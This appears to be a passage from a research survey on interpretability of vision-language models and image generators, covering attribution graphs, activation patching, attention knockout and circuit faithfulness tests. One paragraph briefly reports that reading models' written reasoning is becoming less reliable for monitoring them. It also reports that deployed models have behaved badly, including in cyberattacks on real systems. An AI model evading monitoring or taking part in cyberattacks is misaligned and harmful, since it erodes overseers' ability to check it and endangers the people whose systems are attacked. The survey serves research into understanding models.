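For a picture of the sum 1 + 2, the graph contained visual features for the numeral 3 and for groups of three objects. Yang and colleagues suggest the model does part of the addition with visual features. But they also found features for mathematical operations in the upper-middle layers and suggest the calculation happens there. They say features that carry out a calculation are hard to distinguish from features that represent its result, so this example doesn't settle how the model adds.

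In another case, the model counted five fingers on a hand with six. The graph had a direct path from the image tokens to the answer "5", through a visual feature for hands and features for the number five. It had no feature for six objects, and "6" scored no higher than unrelated digits such as 7. The model therefore seems to have answered from its knowledge of hands instead of counting. Yang and colleagues suspect that the encoder did not represent the sixth finger strongly enough. The graph does not include the encoder, so it cannot be used to confirm this. The transcoders might also have failed to learn a feature for six.

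Yang and colleagues report that features responding to both a thing's appearance and its meaning emerge only around layer 20. In earlier layers the two are mostly represented separately, although they seemed to combine sooner in the addition example. The researchers inspected selected graphs by hand and did not count all the features in each layer. Firmer evidence would require something like the patching experiments that compare a model's circuits for images and text.

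Most of the evidence from Gemma is individual cases like these. Yang and colleagues ran the interventions on the replacement model, with transcoders in place of the MLP blocks, and judged the changes by inspection. They say the amount of manual work makes quantitative evaluation difficult. Their results show that attribution graphs can suggest plausible explanations of a vision-language model's answers, but not how often those explanations are right.

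### Grounded words and hallucinated answers

In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) studied the same Gemma model with new transcoders, each with 40,960 features and at most 64 active at once. For comparison, they trained sparse autoencoders of the same size on the MLP outputs.

They first studied nouns and adjectives in photograph captions. For each word, they scored every feature by activation times gradient, added up the scores for each image patch, and removed the 1, 5 or 10 highest-scoring patches. In their examples, removing the patches chosen with transcoders lowered the word's probability more than removing those chosen with sparse autoencoders. The graphs linked each word to a few image regions that matched its meaning.

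A control experiment paired unrelated photographs with questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" The highest-scoring patches were not visibly related to the answer, removing them changed almost nothing, and the graphs had very few connections from image tokens to the answer. This supports the claim that the method responds to real visual evidence. However, the control changed the task as well as the word, so a closer comparison would use words such as "the" and "of" from the same captions.

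The comparison with sparse autoencoders is less convincing. According to the published formula, the scores of all features in a layer add up to the dot product of the gradient and the reconstructed MLP output, apart from a constant, regardless of how the features divide that output. The two kinds of network reconstructed the output about equally well, leaving 4.9% and 4.8% of the variance unexplained. Any difference between the patch scores must therefore come from the constants and the reconstruction errors, not from transcoders having found better features.

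Damianos and colleagues also asked whether the shape of a graph can reveal a hallucination. They used 150 answers to questions from HaloQuest, a benchmark designed to provoke hallucinations. GPT-5 labelled 50 answers as correct and 100 as hallucinated. Five measures describe each graph:

| Measure | Correct | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of nodes on a path | 3.138 | 3.129 |
| Layers spanned by a path | 32.30 | 32.34 |
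| Distance between a path's ends, in tokens | 69.6 | 64.5 |
| Spread of activation across features (entropy) | 3.748 | 3.705 |
| Share of activation in the strongest feature | 5.02% | 5.31% |

The last three differences were statistically significant but small. A classifier using all five measures reached an AUC of 0.68. Random guessing scored 0.55 in the same test, above the expected 0.5, which suggests how noisy results from such a small sample are.

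Token distance influenced the classifier more than any other measure. It may partly reflect the length of the prompt or answer, which one could measure without a graph. Damianos and colleagues do not claim that their classifier can compete with methods that use the model's output. The result is a reason to study the graphs of hallucinated answers further, but the classifier is far from a usable detector.

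They also found that only 4 of the 40,960 features in a layer were active for just one word, while about half were active for 21 to 100 different words. They conclude that the features don't have single meanings. But counting words is a strict test, because a feature for dogs could be active for "dog", "puppy", "brown" and "running" and still have a clear meaning.

### Tracing a prompt into a generated image

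In an image generator, information flows the other way, from the words to the picture. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traces this flow in FLUX.1[schnell], which turns random noise into an image in four denoising steps. Each step runs the same network on the prompt and the current noisy image.

The network's first 19 blocks keep text and image tokens in separate residual streams, each with its own MLP blocks. The streams exchange information only through attention, where each token can attend to both text and image tokens. The next 38 blocks combine the two streams. Mazur and colleagues trained one transcoder per stream in each of the first 16 blocks, 32 in all. Each transcoder also receives the denoising step as an input. Without this input, one text transcoder had about twice the error.

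The edge formula is the same as before, except that a fixed factor scales each MLP output. It also produces edges between the text and image streams. For example, if a text feature for "red" adds its vector to the text stream, attention copies part of that vector into the image stream, where it can affect an image feature's activation.

Each graph explains one target feature at one position and one denoising step, such as a feature for red on one patch of a stop sign. It does not explain the whole image or cover the network's last 41 blocks.

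Tracing every feature back to the input would take too many backward passes, so the method uses at most 1,000. It repeatedly expands the features with the strongest known influence on the target and puts the contributions of the rest into additional error nodes. It then sums copies of the same feature across positions, which shrinks the graph but can hide contributions that cancel each other. After pruning, the median graph has 310 nodes for an image target and 493 for a text target, with thousands of edges in both cases.

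Because the edges add up, one can measure how much of the target each part of a graph accounts for. These are averages over the 86 graphs used in the paper's case studies:

| Target | Earlier features | Error nodes | Input embeddings | Lost to thresholds and pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image feature | 46.1% | 30.1% | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| Text feature | 84.1% | 3.5% | 5.9% | 6.5% |

Features therefore explain less than half of a typical image target, and nearly a third comes from nodes that nobody can interpret.

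Mazur and colleagues also checked the graphs against the original network. They removed 30 influential features from each graph, one at a time, and measured how much the other 29 changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the graph's predictions averaged 0.68 for image targets and 0.55 for text targets. Text graphs are more complete but predict the effects of removal less well. The comparison used absolute values, so it does not test whether features that appear inhibitory really are.

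The graphs change greatly during denoising. Across 20 image targets, the share of attribution from the text stream fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last. An intervention confirmed earlier research showing that the prompt matters most at the start. Suppressing the text features for "cat" in the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of images, but suppressing them in the last two steps did not remove it from any.

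The pattern was nearly the same in FLUX.1[dev], a related model that takes 50 steps. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the text stream still supplied about 36% of the attribution late in the process.

### Interventions on generated images

In these experiments, Mazur and colleagues multiplied a feature's activation by a factor α and judged the final image. Only the MLP block containing the feature used a transcoder, so the model being tested was closer to the original than in the Gemma tests. Human annotators compared images without knowing which intervention had produced them.

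However, the interventions were very strong. Multiplying a feature's activation by α = 0 would be enough to ablate it, but many experiments used values from −15 to −80. At α = −15, an activation of 2 becomes −30, although the transcoder's features are never negative in normal use. Such a test can show that a feature can change an image, but not how much it contributed to the original one.

One graph for a baseball bat included features for related words such as "batter" and "glove", which were not in the prompt. Suppressing these context features usually left a plain wooden stick. The annotators judged that the object kept its shape but lost its identity in 87.5% of images, compared with 27.1% after suppressing the features for the bat itself. When a vision-language model labelled the same images, the first figure was only 37.5%, so the measured size of the effect depends on the labeller.

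The most careful comparison tested whether graphs help to choose features. Image generators often draw a stop sign in red even when the prompt asks for a white one. Mazur and colleagues suppressed an image feature for red together with three text features, which they chose in four different ways. They generated 30 images for each of eight prompts:

| How the three text features were chosen | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
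|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| None, only the image feature suppressed | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Most active compared with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Most often active together with the image feature | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| From the attribution graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

Choosing features with the graph worked slightly better for producing the requested colour than choosing features that are often active together, but the difference was not statistically significant. It also destroyed fewer objects, and nearly all of those it did destroy came from one prompt, for a blue strawberry, which failed in all 30 images. The difference in destroyed objects was smaller when measured with the vision-language model, and was not significant either.

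The advantage was clearer in the other two generators, where only the vision-language model judged the results. Among images that were originally red, the features selected using the graph produced the requested colour in 82% of cases on FLUX.1[dev] and 66% on Stable Diffusion, compared with 63% and 41% for features that were often active together. On Stable Diffusion, the graph-selected features still destroyed a third of the objects.

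A graph can also show inhibition that a list of active features would not. In the graph for a cat feature, one text feature was active on the word "dog" and had many negative edges. Suppressing the dog features alone turned a dog into a cat in 1 of 36 images, and inverting this inhibitory feature alone never did. Doing both produced a cat in 13 of 36. The combined intervention used lower strengths, which makes the result more impressive, but it also means the conditions differ in strength as well as in which features were changed.

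Some interventions based on the graphs barely worked. For the prompt "a room without a cat", the text stream contained features for emptiness, but amplifying them raised the share of images without a cat only from 8.75% to 12.5%. Suppressing the cat features removed the cat from all 80 images. Mazur and colleagues conclude that the prompt's meaning is present in the text stream but does not reach the image stream.

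These examples came from an exploratory search through about 150 graphs. The blind labels make the individual results more reliable than those for Gemma, but they don't show how often a graph of a randomly chosen feature would lead to a successful intervention.

### What fixed attention leaves out

Suppose a photograph shows a red car on the left and a blue one on the right, and the question is about the car on the left. An attribution graph could show that a "red" feature on the left-hand car contributes to the answer, but not why the model attended to that car instead of the other. The word "left" may have much of its effect by changing the attention weights, and the graph omits that effect because it treats those weights as fixed.

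Words for location can still enter a graph through the content that attention heads copy. For a prompt with a red house on the left and a blue car on the right, Mazur and colleagues found "left" features in the graph for red. When they suppressed these and amplified the "right" features, the red object moved to the right in 85% of images. But they found no clear features for location in the image stream. The graph therefore doesn't show how the word determines where the object appears, and attention is an obvious candidate for the mechanism.

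Path patching can separate the content an attention head moves from the inputs that set its attention weights, as in the two-layer text model described earlier, but neither the Gemma graphs nor the FLUX graphs do this. The gap is larger for questions about where something is, or which of several objects has a property, than for naming a single object.

### Labour, cost and changing priorities

Yang and colleagues trained the transcoders for Gemma in about 60 hours on eight H100 GPUs, or 480 GPU-hours. Computing one graph for a simple question then took 20 minutes on a single GPU, and finding example inputs for its roughly 1,000 features took another 20 GPU-hours. People then had to name and group the features. A graph often contained many near-duplicate visual features, and Yang and colleagues consider existing automatic labelling methods too expensive.

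For FLUX.1[schnell], training all the transcoders took roughly 55 GPU-hours, and each graph took about 40 minutes. Mazur and colleagues inspected 50–100 nodes in each of about 150 graphs, or at least 7,500 nodes in total. Using the model's own neurons, as Cammarata proposes, would avoid training transcoders, but a person or an automated system would still have to interpret the nodes.

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed attribution graphs, used to focus on fully understanding models by decomposing them into interpretable parts. Over the past year, it has moved towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering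 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to monitor them. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents in which its models behaved badly, including cyberattacks on real systems. Tracing could still help find the cause of a particular incident, but that is a narrower goal than fully explaining the network.

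## Patching and blocked attention in vision-language models

Attribution graphs hold attention fixed, so they don't show what determines which parts of an image a model attends to. Researchers can study this in the original network, without training transcoders, by copying activations between runs or by blocking attention from some tokens to others.

### Causal tracing in BLIP

In *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) built what they describe as the first causal tracing tool for a vision-language model. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that corrupts the input and then restores one clean activation at a time. They applied it to BLIP, which has an image encoder, a question encoder and an answer decoder. Text tokens in the question encoder attend to the image encoder's outputs through cross-attention.

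BLIP represents an image as 577 vectors. Palit and colleagues multiplied all of them by random noise, then restored the clean activation of one token in one layer:

restoration = (p(restored) − p(corrupted)) / (p(clean) − p(corrupted))

Here p is the probability of the correct answer. If noise lowers it from 0.8 to 0.2 and restoring one activation raises it to 0.5, the score is 0.5.

On 200 questions about colour, restoration had a large effect only in the last of the question encoder's 12 layers and the last three layers of the decoder. Palit and colleagues suggest that BLIP may process image and question separately until the end, or that its final layers may override earlier ones that still matter a little. The test also favours late layers, because the question encoder attends to the image in every layer. After an early restoration, the remaining layers still read the noisy image.

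### Swapping images instead of adding noise

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, replaced the noise with a second photograph that differs in one respect. If the original image shows a puppy lying on grass, the corrupted image might show a goat lying on grass, and the question offers both animals as answers. One of their three datasets varies the subject, verb or object of a scene, another varies the state of an object (such as a modern or ancient building), and the third varies a facial expression.

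BLIP's middle MLP layers had large effects with these swaps, whereas only the last MLP layer did with noise. Editing a single photograph with an image generator gave nearly the same pattern as swapping photographs, so the late-layer result from noise was probably at least partly an artefact. The swaps also have a weakness, because the paired photographs often have different backgrounds and a restored activation may carry information about the scene as well as the animal.

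Golovanevsky and colleagues then patched single attention heads and looked for "universal" ones, whose effect was at least two standard deviations above average in every task. BLIP had three:

- Head 0 in layer 3 attends to the object that a word names.
- Head 3 in layer 5 mostly attends away from that object.
- Head 11 in layer 0 reduces attention to a few uninformative patches that otherwise receive very high weights.

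In LLaVA, every head that was universal for both image and text swaps did the same thing as BLIP's head 11. Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that BLIP's cross-attention heads link words to image regions while LLaVA's self-attention heads do not. The patching is good evidence that these heads affect the answer, but the descriptions of what they do are less certain because they come from looking at attention maps.

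### Blocking attention

Attention knockout blocks the direct flow of information from one group of tokens to another, such as from image tokens to question tokens. An attention head computes a score for each pair of tokens, then converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. Knockout sets the scores for the chosen pairs to −∞, which makes their weights zero. The other weights grow so that the total is still 1.

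Blocking a single layer often has little effect because, as *VLA-Trace* (2026) points out, information can bypass it through the residual stream. Researchers therefore block several neighbouring layers at once. *Instruction Anchor* (2026) uses a window of three layers and reports similar results with other window sizes.

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used windows of nine layers in four LLaVA models. They tested six types of question about photographs, such as "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?", and kept only questions that the models answered correctly. These are the changes in the answer's probability in LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers:

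| Blocked route | Layers with the largest effect | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Image to question | 0–4 | about −60% on average |
| Image to question | around 10 | about −21% for four question types, less for two |
| Question to last position | middle layers | up to −30% for questions like the one about the door |
| Image to last position | none for most types | little or none |

Zhang and colleagues next divided the image patches by whether they contained an object mentioned in the question. Blocking the patches without one caused most of the early drop, and blocking the object's patches caused most of the later drop. They conclude that the question tokens first receive general information about the whole image, then details of the relevant objects. The result then passes from the question tokens to the last position.

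The order is plausible, but the layer numbers are approximate, since a nine-layer window centred on layer 4 covers layers 0 to 8. "General" is also an interpretation, because the image encoder has already mixed information between patches, so a patch outside the object may carry information about it. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) found the same route from question to last position in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a model that also processes video and sound.

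### Two routes to the answer

Knockout shows whether a model can manage without a route, which is different from whether it normally uses the route. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, tested normal use by patching. They gave Qwen3-VL-4B the same question with two different images and copied the text tokens' activations from one run into the other, in every layer. The text tokens then held evidence from one image and the image tokens held evidence from the other. The table shows how often the answer followed the text tokens:

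| Task | Simple shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Name an object | 0% | 3.3% |
| Say where one object is relative to another | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Say where an object is in the image | 0% | 89.9% |

The last position therefore gets information mainly from the image tokens when the model names objects, while information about spatial relations goes through the text. Listing the possible answers in the prompt shifted object naming towards the text route.

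Yet blocking the last position's attention to the image changed accuracy by less than 4 points in every task, including object naming. The text tokens also hold a usable copy of the information. When Salazar and colleagues replaced the image with noise but kept the text activations from the original run, the model still named the object correctly in 100% of the simple images and 82% of the photographs. A researcher using only knockout would wrongly conclude that the direct route from the image to the last position plays no part in naming objects.

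This helps explain why Zhang and colleagues found so little direct flow. Three of their six question types list the possible answers, which favours the text route. Only one type, an open question about attributes, showed a slight direct effect.

The timing of the block also matters. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, cut access to the image while a model was writing its answer. Accuracy fell if they did this before the model had stated the relevant attribute, even though the model had already processed the whole question with the image available.

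### Gaze heads

Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, looked for the heads that read the image as a model describes it. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B comic strips with six panels and asked about each panel in turn. Each of the model's 1,152 heads received a score:

gaze score = (1/6) Σ_k A_kk

A_kk is the attention from the last prompt token to panel k when the question is about panel k, averaged over 500 strips. The 100 heads with the highest scores are the "gaze heads", and most of them are in layers 20–28. When the model describes a whole strip, their attention moves from panel to panel along with the text.

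To test whether these heads control the description, Gandikota and Bau changed their attention scores so that the only part of the image they could attend to was one chosen panel. They then asked what was happening in the strip, and a language model judged which panel the answer described. Guessing would give 16.7%. For other models, they used the number of heads that worked best:

| Model | Gaze heads redirected | Other heads redirected | All heads redirected |
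|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.1% | 14.6% | 0.9% |
| Ovis1.5-8B | 68.7% | 13.0% | 2.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 62.7% | 31.0% | 0.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 39.0% | 13.8% | 0.0% |
| Bunny-3B | 8.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Redirecting every head made the output incoherent. Random heads are a weak control because many may hardly attend to the image, but Gandikota and Bau also tried two published sets of heads chosen for strong or concentrated attention to images. Redirecting either set worked better than chance but worse than redirecting the gaze heads. On ordinary photographs, redirecting the gaze heads to an object made the model name it 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% for other heads.

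The method worked poorly in models whose image encoder stayed frozen while the rest of the model was trained to use it. Bunny and Ovis start from the same encoder, but only Ovis trains it further. Gandikota and Bau offer the frozen encoder only as a possible explanation, since the models differ in other ways. It would be consistent with Golovanevsky and colleagues' failure to find attention heads in LLaVA that link words to image regions.

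### How the model chooses where to look

Redirecting the gaze heads doesn't show what normally directs them. To investigate this, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, showed Qwen3-VL-8B strips of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" They copied activations from a source run into a target run with a different image and question.

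They designed each pair so that the new answer reveals what the patch carried. Suppose the source's star is in panel 5. If the patch carries the source's answer, the target run gives the letter from the source image. If it carries only a location, the target run gives the letter in panel 5 of its own image. The experiments revealed three steps:

1. At the word "star", 16 "binding heads" in layers 15–21 match the word to a panel. Copying their outputs transferred the location in 85.9% of cases.
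2. Another 16 "relay heads", mostly in layers 19–23, bring the location to the colon just before the answer. Copying the values they read transferred it in 87.5% of cases.
3. At the colon, 32 gaze heads in layers 19–34 use the location to read the letter from the image. Copying their queries, which determine what they attend to, transferred it in 74.0% of cases.

The 100 gaze heads from the earlier paper reached only 64.2% in the last test, even though they include 23 of the 32 new heads. Selecting heads by patching gave a smaller and more effective set than selecting them by where they attend, at least for reading letters.

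Here the text tokens carry the location and the gaze heads retrieve the content, so the model uses both routes that Salazar and colleagues describe to produce one answer. The experiment also shows how a word in the question determines which object the model reads.

The backup routes appear here too. When the gaze heads were blocked from the image, the model still answered correctly in 88.2% of cases, because tokens between "star" and the colon had also picked up information about the letter. Blocking both routes reduced accuracy to 2.6%.

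When several panels match, the model has to track its progress through them. Gandikota and colleagues found that the comma after each answer stores a position in the image, and the model usually continues with the next matching panel after that position. On photographs, blocking the comma's attention to the object just described made the model name the same object again in 79.6% of cases.

### Separate circuits for images and text

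Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, asked whether a model solves a problem the same way when the problem is presented as an image and as text. They used five tasks, including counting objects, arithmetic and recalling facts. In the counting task, the model sees either a picture of several objects or a list of their names.

They studied Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. They treated each attention head or MLP neuron at a particular token position as a unit, and scored the units using attribution patching with integrated gradients. The corrupted input was a random prompt with a different answer. For each task and format, they kept the smallest circuit with faithfulness above 80%. On average, text circuits contained 7% of the units and image circuits contained 15%.

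To compare the circuits, they measured the Jaccard similarity of their units and corrected it for chance:

normalised overlap = (overlap − random overlap) / (1 − random overlap)

If two circuits overlap by 0.28 and random circuits of the same sizes overlap by 0.12, the overlap corrected for chance is (0.28 − 0.12) / (1 − 0.12) = 0.18, or 18%. The actual average was also 18%. It was close to zero at the image or list tokens, 12% at the question tokens and 38% at the last position.

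Nikankin and colleagues then swapped parts between the text and image circuits. Swapping the units at the question tokens or at the last position barely reduced faithfulness in either direction. Swapping the units that process the image or list reduced it to the level of random units. Different units therefore seem to do similar work once the model reaches the question. The 18% overlap may also exaggerate how separate the two mechanisms are, because the scoring could have selected different members of a redundant group.

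The models were generally more accurate on text than on images. Nikankin and colleagues found that image tokens become more similar to the matching text tokens in later layers, after much of their information has moved to the question tokens. They therefore copied the image tokens' activations from a late layer into an early one and ran the model again. Accuracy on images rose by an average of 4.6 points, which closed about 32% of the gap. The gain was 17.8 points for sentiment in Pixtral but only 0.3 for factual recall in Qwen2-VL.

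Doing the same to text prompts helped less in about 79% of cases, so the extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. But the researchers tried hundreds of combinations of layers for each task and reported the best result, which may inflate the gain.

### When image and text merge

These results appear to put the meeting of image and text at very different depths:

| Model | Evidence | Finding | Layers |
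|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | blocked attention | image information reaches the question | 0–4 and around 10, of 40 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | patching | a word in the question selects an image region | 15–21 of 36 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | patching | the answer position reads that region | 19–34 of 36 |
| Gemma-3-4B | transcoder features | single features respond to both appearance and meaning | from about 20, of 34 |

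The last row, which comes from the attribution graphs of Yang and colleagues, is compatible with the first because the two methods measure different things. Knockout detects when information arrives at the question tokens, but the information could stay in a separate visual form for many layers before any feature combines it with a word's meaning. The slow increase in similarity that Nikankin and colleagues measured also suggests early arrival and late merging. So does *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026), which found that in LLaVA-1.5-7B, information available only from the image declines with depth, while information available only from language rises sharply in the late layers.

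The models differ in design and training, so some of the spread in the table may not be due to method. Applying knockout and transcoders to the same model would be a fairer comparison.

### Why blocked attention can mislead

Suppose an attention head assigns 80% of a token's attention to the image and 10% to each of two words. If knockout blocks attention to the image, the weights on the words rise to 50% each, so the head adds five times as much of each word's content to the residual stream. Later layers may never have received such a mixture in training. A drop in accuracy could mean that the model needed the image, or only that the unusual input disrupted those layers.

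Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, measured how often blocking attention pushes the length of the residual stream vector outside its normal range, defined to include 98% of ordinary runs. The models had to match a shape in one image to its copy in another, with four options. In Qwen3-VL-8B, Zhang found 32 heads that compare the images and blocked their attention from the second image to the first. The length left the normal range on 53% of items. In InternVL3.5-8B, where Zhang found 16 such heads, it did so on only 1.9%.

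Zhang also tried two gentler operations that keep the total attention to the first image the same. One spreads it evenly over that image's tokens, and the other shuffles it among them. These are the results for 500 items in Qwen3-VL-8B, which originally got 41.2% right:

| Operation | Drop in accuracy, all items | Drop, items still in the normal range |
|---|---|---|
| Block | 17.4 points | 3.1 points |
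| Spread evenly | 17.2 points | 18.0 points |
| Shuffle | 18.2 points | 19.3 points |

The heads matter, since the gentler operations also reduce accuracy to about chance. Blocking alone could not have established this, because most of its effect came from items in an abnormal state. The gentler operations don't fully rule out abnormal states either, since a vector can have a normal length and still point in an unusual direction.

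Blocking can also change where a computation happens. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) blocked attention in the last 6, 12, 18 or all 24 layers of LLaVA-13B's image encoder. As it blocked more layers, object parts became identifiable in later layers of the language model. A layer that looks important under knockout may therefore be compensating for the missing information, and may do something else when nothing is blocked.

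## Testing whether a circuit explains the prediction

A circuit is a claim about the intact network, namely that these parts, connected in this way, produced the answer. Most tests change the network and look at what happens to the output, so they support that claim only indirectly. Each test below rules out something that the ones above it leave open:

| Test | What a pass means | What a fail means |
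|---|---|---|
| Keep only the circuit | The circuit is enough to produce the answer | The circuit lacks something, or the replacement values disrupted it |
| Remove the circuit | The rest of the network can't produce the answer | Another route can produce it, perhaps one that was inactive before |
| Compare with random circuits of equal size | The choice of parts matters | Almost any subgraph of this size would do |
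| Randomise the weights and repeat the analysis | The result depends on what the network learned | The result mostly reflects the image or the architecture |
| Compare with a known circuit | The method can find the real route, at least in that network | The method misses real edges or adds false ones |

### From pixels to edges

Heatmaps have their own versions of the first two tests. Insertion starts with an image in which every pixel has a neutral value and restores the pixels in the order that the heatmap ranks them. Deletion starts with the photograph and removes the pixels in the same order. Both record the probability p of the class along the way:

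insertion score = average of p(only the top-ranked pixels) over several fractions of the image

deletion score = average of p(all but the top-ranked pixels) over several fractions of the image

If the probability of "zebra" is 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels restored, the insertion score is the average of those probabilities, 3.4 / 5 = 0.68. A good heatmap has a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

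*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) follows the usual practice of replacing missing pixels with a blurred image for insertion and with zeros for deletion. In one comparison on 500 photographs, the same heatmap method scored 0.49 on insertion with zeros and 0.63 with blur, so scores are comparable only if the replacement is the same.

The same curves can be drawn for circuits, with edges instead of pixels and faithfulness instead of probability. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. They summarise the curve with the circuit performance ratio (CPR), which is the area under it, and the circuit-model distance (CMD), which is the area between it and a faithfulness of 1.

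CPR rewards higher faithfulness even above 1, while CMD rewards faithfulness close to 1. Suppose faithfulness is 0 with no edges, 1.4 with half of them and 1 with all of them. The area under straight lines joining these values gives a CPR of 0.95, and the same calculation on their distances from 1 gives a CMD of 0.45. Raising the middle value from 1.4 to 2 would improve CPR but make CMD worse. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a CPR of 3.20 for EAP-IG on one language-model task. On average, those circuits therefore had about three times the intact model's preference for the right answer, which makes them a poor description of that model.

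A curve also avoids comparing circuits at a single threshold. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) compared two versions of GPT-2 small, one given ordinary extra training and one trained to resist adversarial attacks. The ordinary version needed fewer edges to reach 70% faithfulness (512 against 1,000), but eight times as many to reach 95% (16,000 against 2,000).

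### What replaces the missing parts

Every test must replace the activations it removes. Researchers use zeros, means, medians, activations from a randomly chosen input, or activations from a matched input such as an inpainted photograph. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) also tests a constant optimised to reduce the model's performance as little as possible.

The choice can reverse the verdict. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, studied registers, extra tokens that have no position in the image and that some vision transformers use for global information. They replaced the registers after every block of a small DINOv3 model and tested how useful its final representations were for two tasks:

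| Replacement for the registers | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 78.5% |
| Zeros | 25.4% | 47.6% |
| Mean activations | 62.1% | 78.6% |
| Noise with the same mean and variance | 62.0% | 78.6% |
| Registers from other images | 62.0% | 78.6% |

Replacing the registers with zeros makes them look indispensable. The other rows show that the network needs something register-like in those positions, but that these tasks don't depend on image-specific information in the registers. The lack of dependence on image-specific information is the relevant finding for tracing evidence from an image to an answer. The gentler replacements can still reveal when a token matters, since replacing the class token with its mean reduced classification accuracy to 0.1%, the level of guessing.

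Replacing the components outside a circuit with disruptive values can also make the circuit look larger than it is. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that language models had to keep more components to perform well when the rest were replaced with zeros instead of means.

Gentle replacements have the opposite risk, because they may still contain the evidence. A mean over zebra photographs, for instance, still contains stripes. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore treat a circuit's accuracy with replacement activations from other inputs as an upper limit on its accuracy alone. Replacing a learned sparse feature with its median often amounts to setting it to zero, because a feature that is inactive on most images has a median of zero.

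Matched inputs can also give odd results. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested two well-known circuits in GPT-2 small in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. One circuit chooses which person receives an object, and the other completes a range of years. When they replaced activations with those from a corrupted prompt, removing either circuit changed the model's behaviour more than removing the whole model did. This did not happen when they replaced activations with zeros. One possible reason is that the rest of the model includes units that count against the right answer, which would push the output further from its original value.

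### Compensation

Removing a part can also change what the remaining parts do. Imagine a small network with a unit A that responds to stripes and a unit B that responds to the shape of a zebra. A suppresses B:

- A = 5
- B = ReLU(5 − 2A) = 0
- zebra logit = A + B = 5

In the intact network, A supplies the whole logit. If we remove A, however, B rises to 5 and the logit stays the same:

| Circuit | Logit with only the circuit | Logit without the circuit |
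|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 5 |

Both circuits therefore score 1 on faithfulness and completeness, like the redundant routes in the first section, even though the intact network used only A. Even together, the two tests can't distinguish the route the network used from one it didn't use.

This happens in real language models. In GPT-2 small, backup heads copy the right name only when the usual heads are disabled. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes a second kind of compensation in the same model. Two heads normally suppress whatever name the usual copying heads promote. When the copying heads were ablated, these two had less to suppress, which accounted for 39% of the compensation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found imperfect compensation for many late heads on ordinary text, in models of different sizes and families.

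A single attention head can also compensate for a blocked token. In an example from *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three tokens with values of 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. Blocking the first token raises the weight on the second to 1, so the output is still 1. Neighbouring patches of a zebra probably hold similar information, so this kind of compensation could be common in vision transformers, but these studies all concern text.

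A large drop after removing a circuit is therefore good evidence that the circuit matters. A small drop is ambiguous, because the circuit may be unimportant or something else may have taken over. Path patching addresses this by holding the other units at their intact values. Removing A while holding B at 0 lowers the logit from 5 to 0, which is A's correct effect. Elimadi instead removes possible substitutes and then checks whether units that seemed weak have become necessary. Removing B has no effect while A is present, but it lowers the logit to 0 once A has been removed.

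### Random circuits and random weights

Comparing a circuit with random ones shows whether the search did better than chance. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 language-model circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100.

A circuit can easily be more faithful than a random set of edges, since many of those edges don't lie on a connected path from input to output. Shi and colleagues built their random circuits from complete paths and made them larger than the circuit being tested. The two GPT-2 circuits were still more faithful than most random circuits with 90% of the model's edges.

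The same two circuits failed all three of the stricter tests in that study:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit should do better than the intact model on about half of the inputs and worse on the other half.
- **Independence:** after removal of the circuit, how well the remaining network does on an input should be unrelated to how well the intact model did.
- **Minimality:** every edge should matter more than an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

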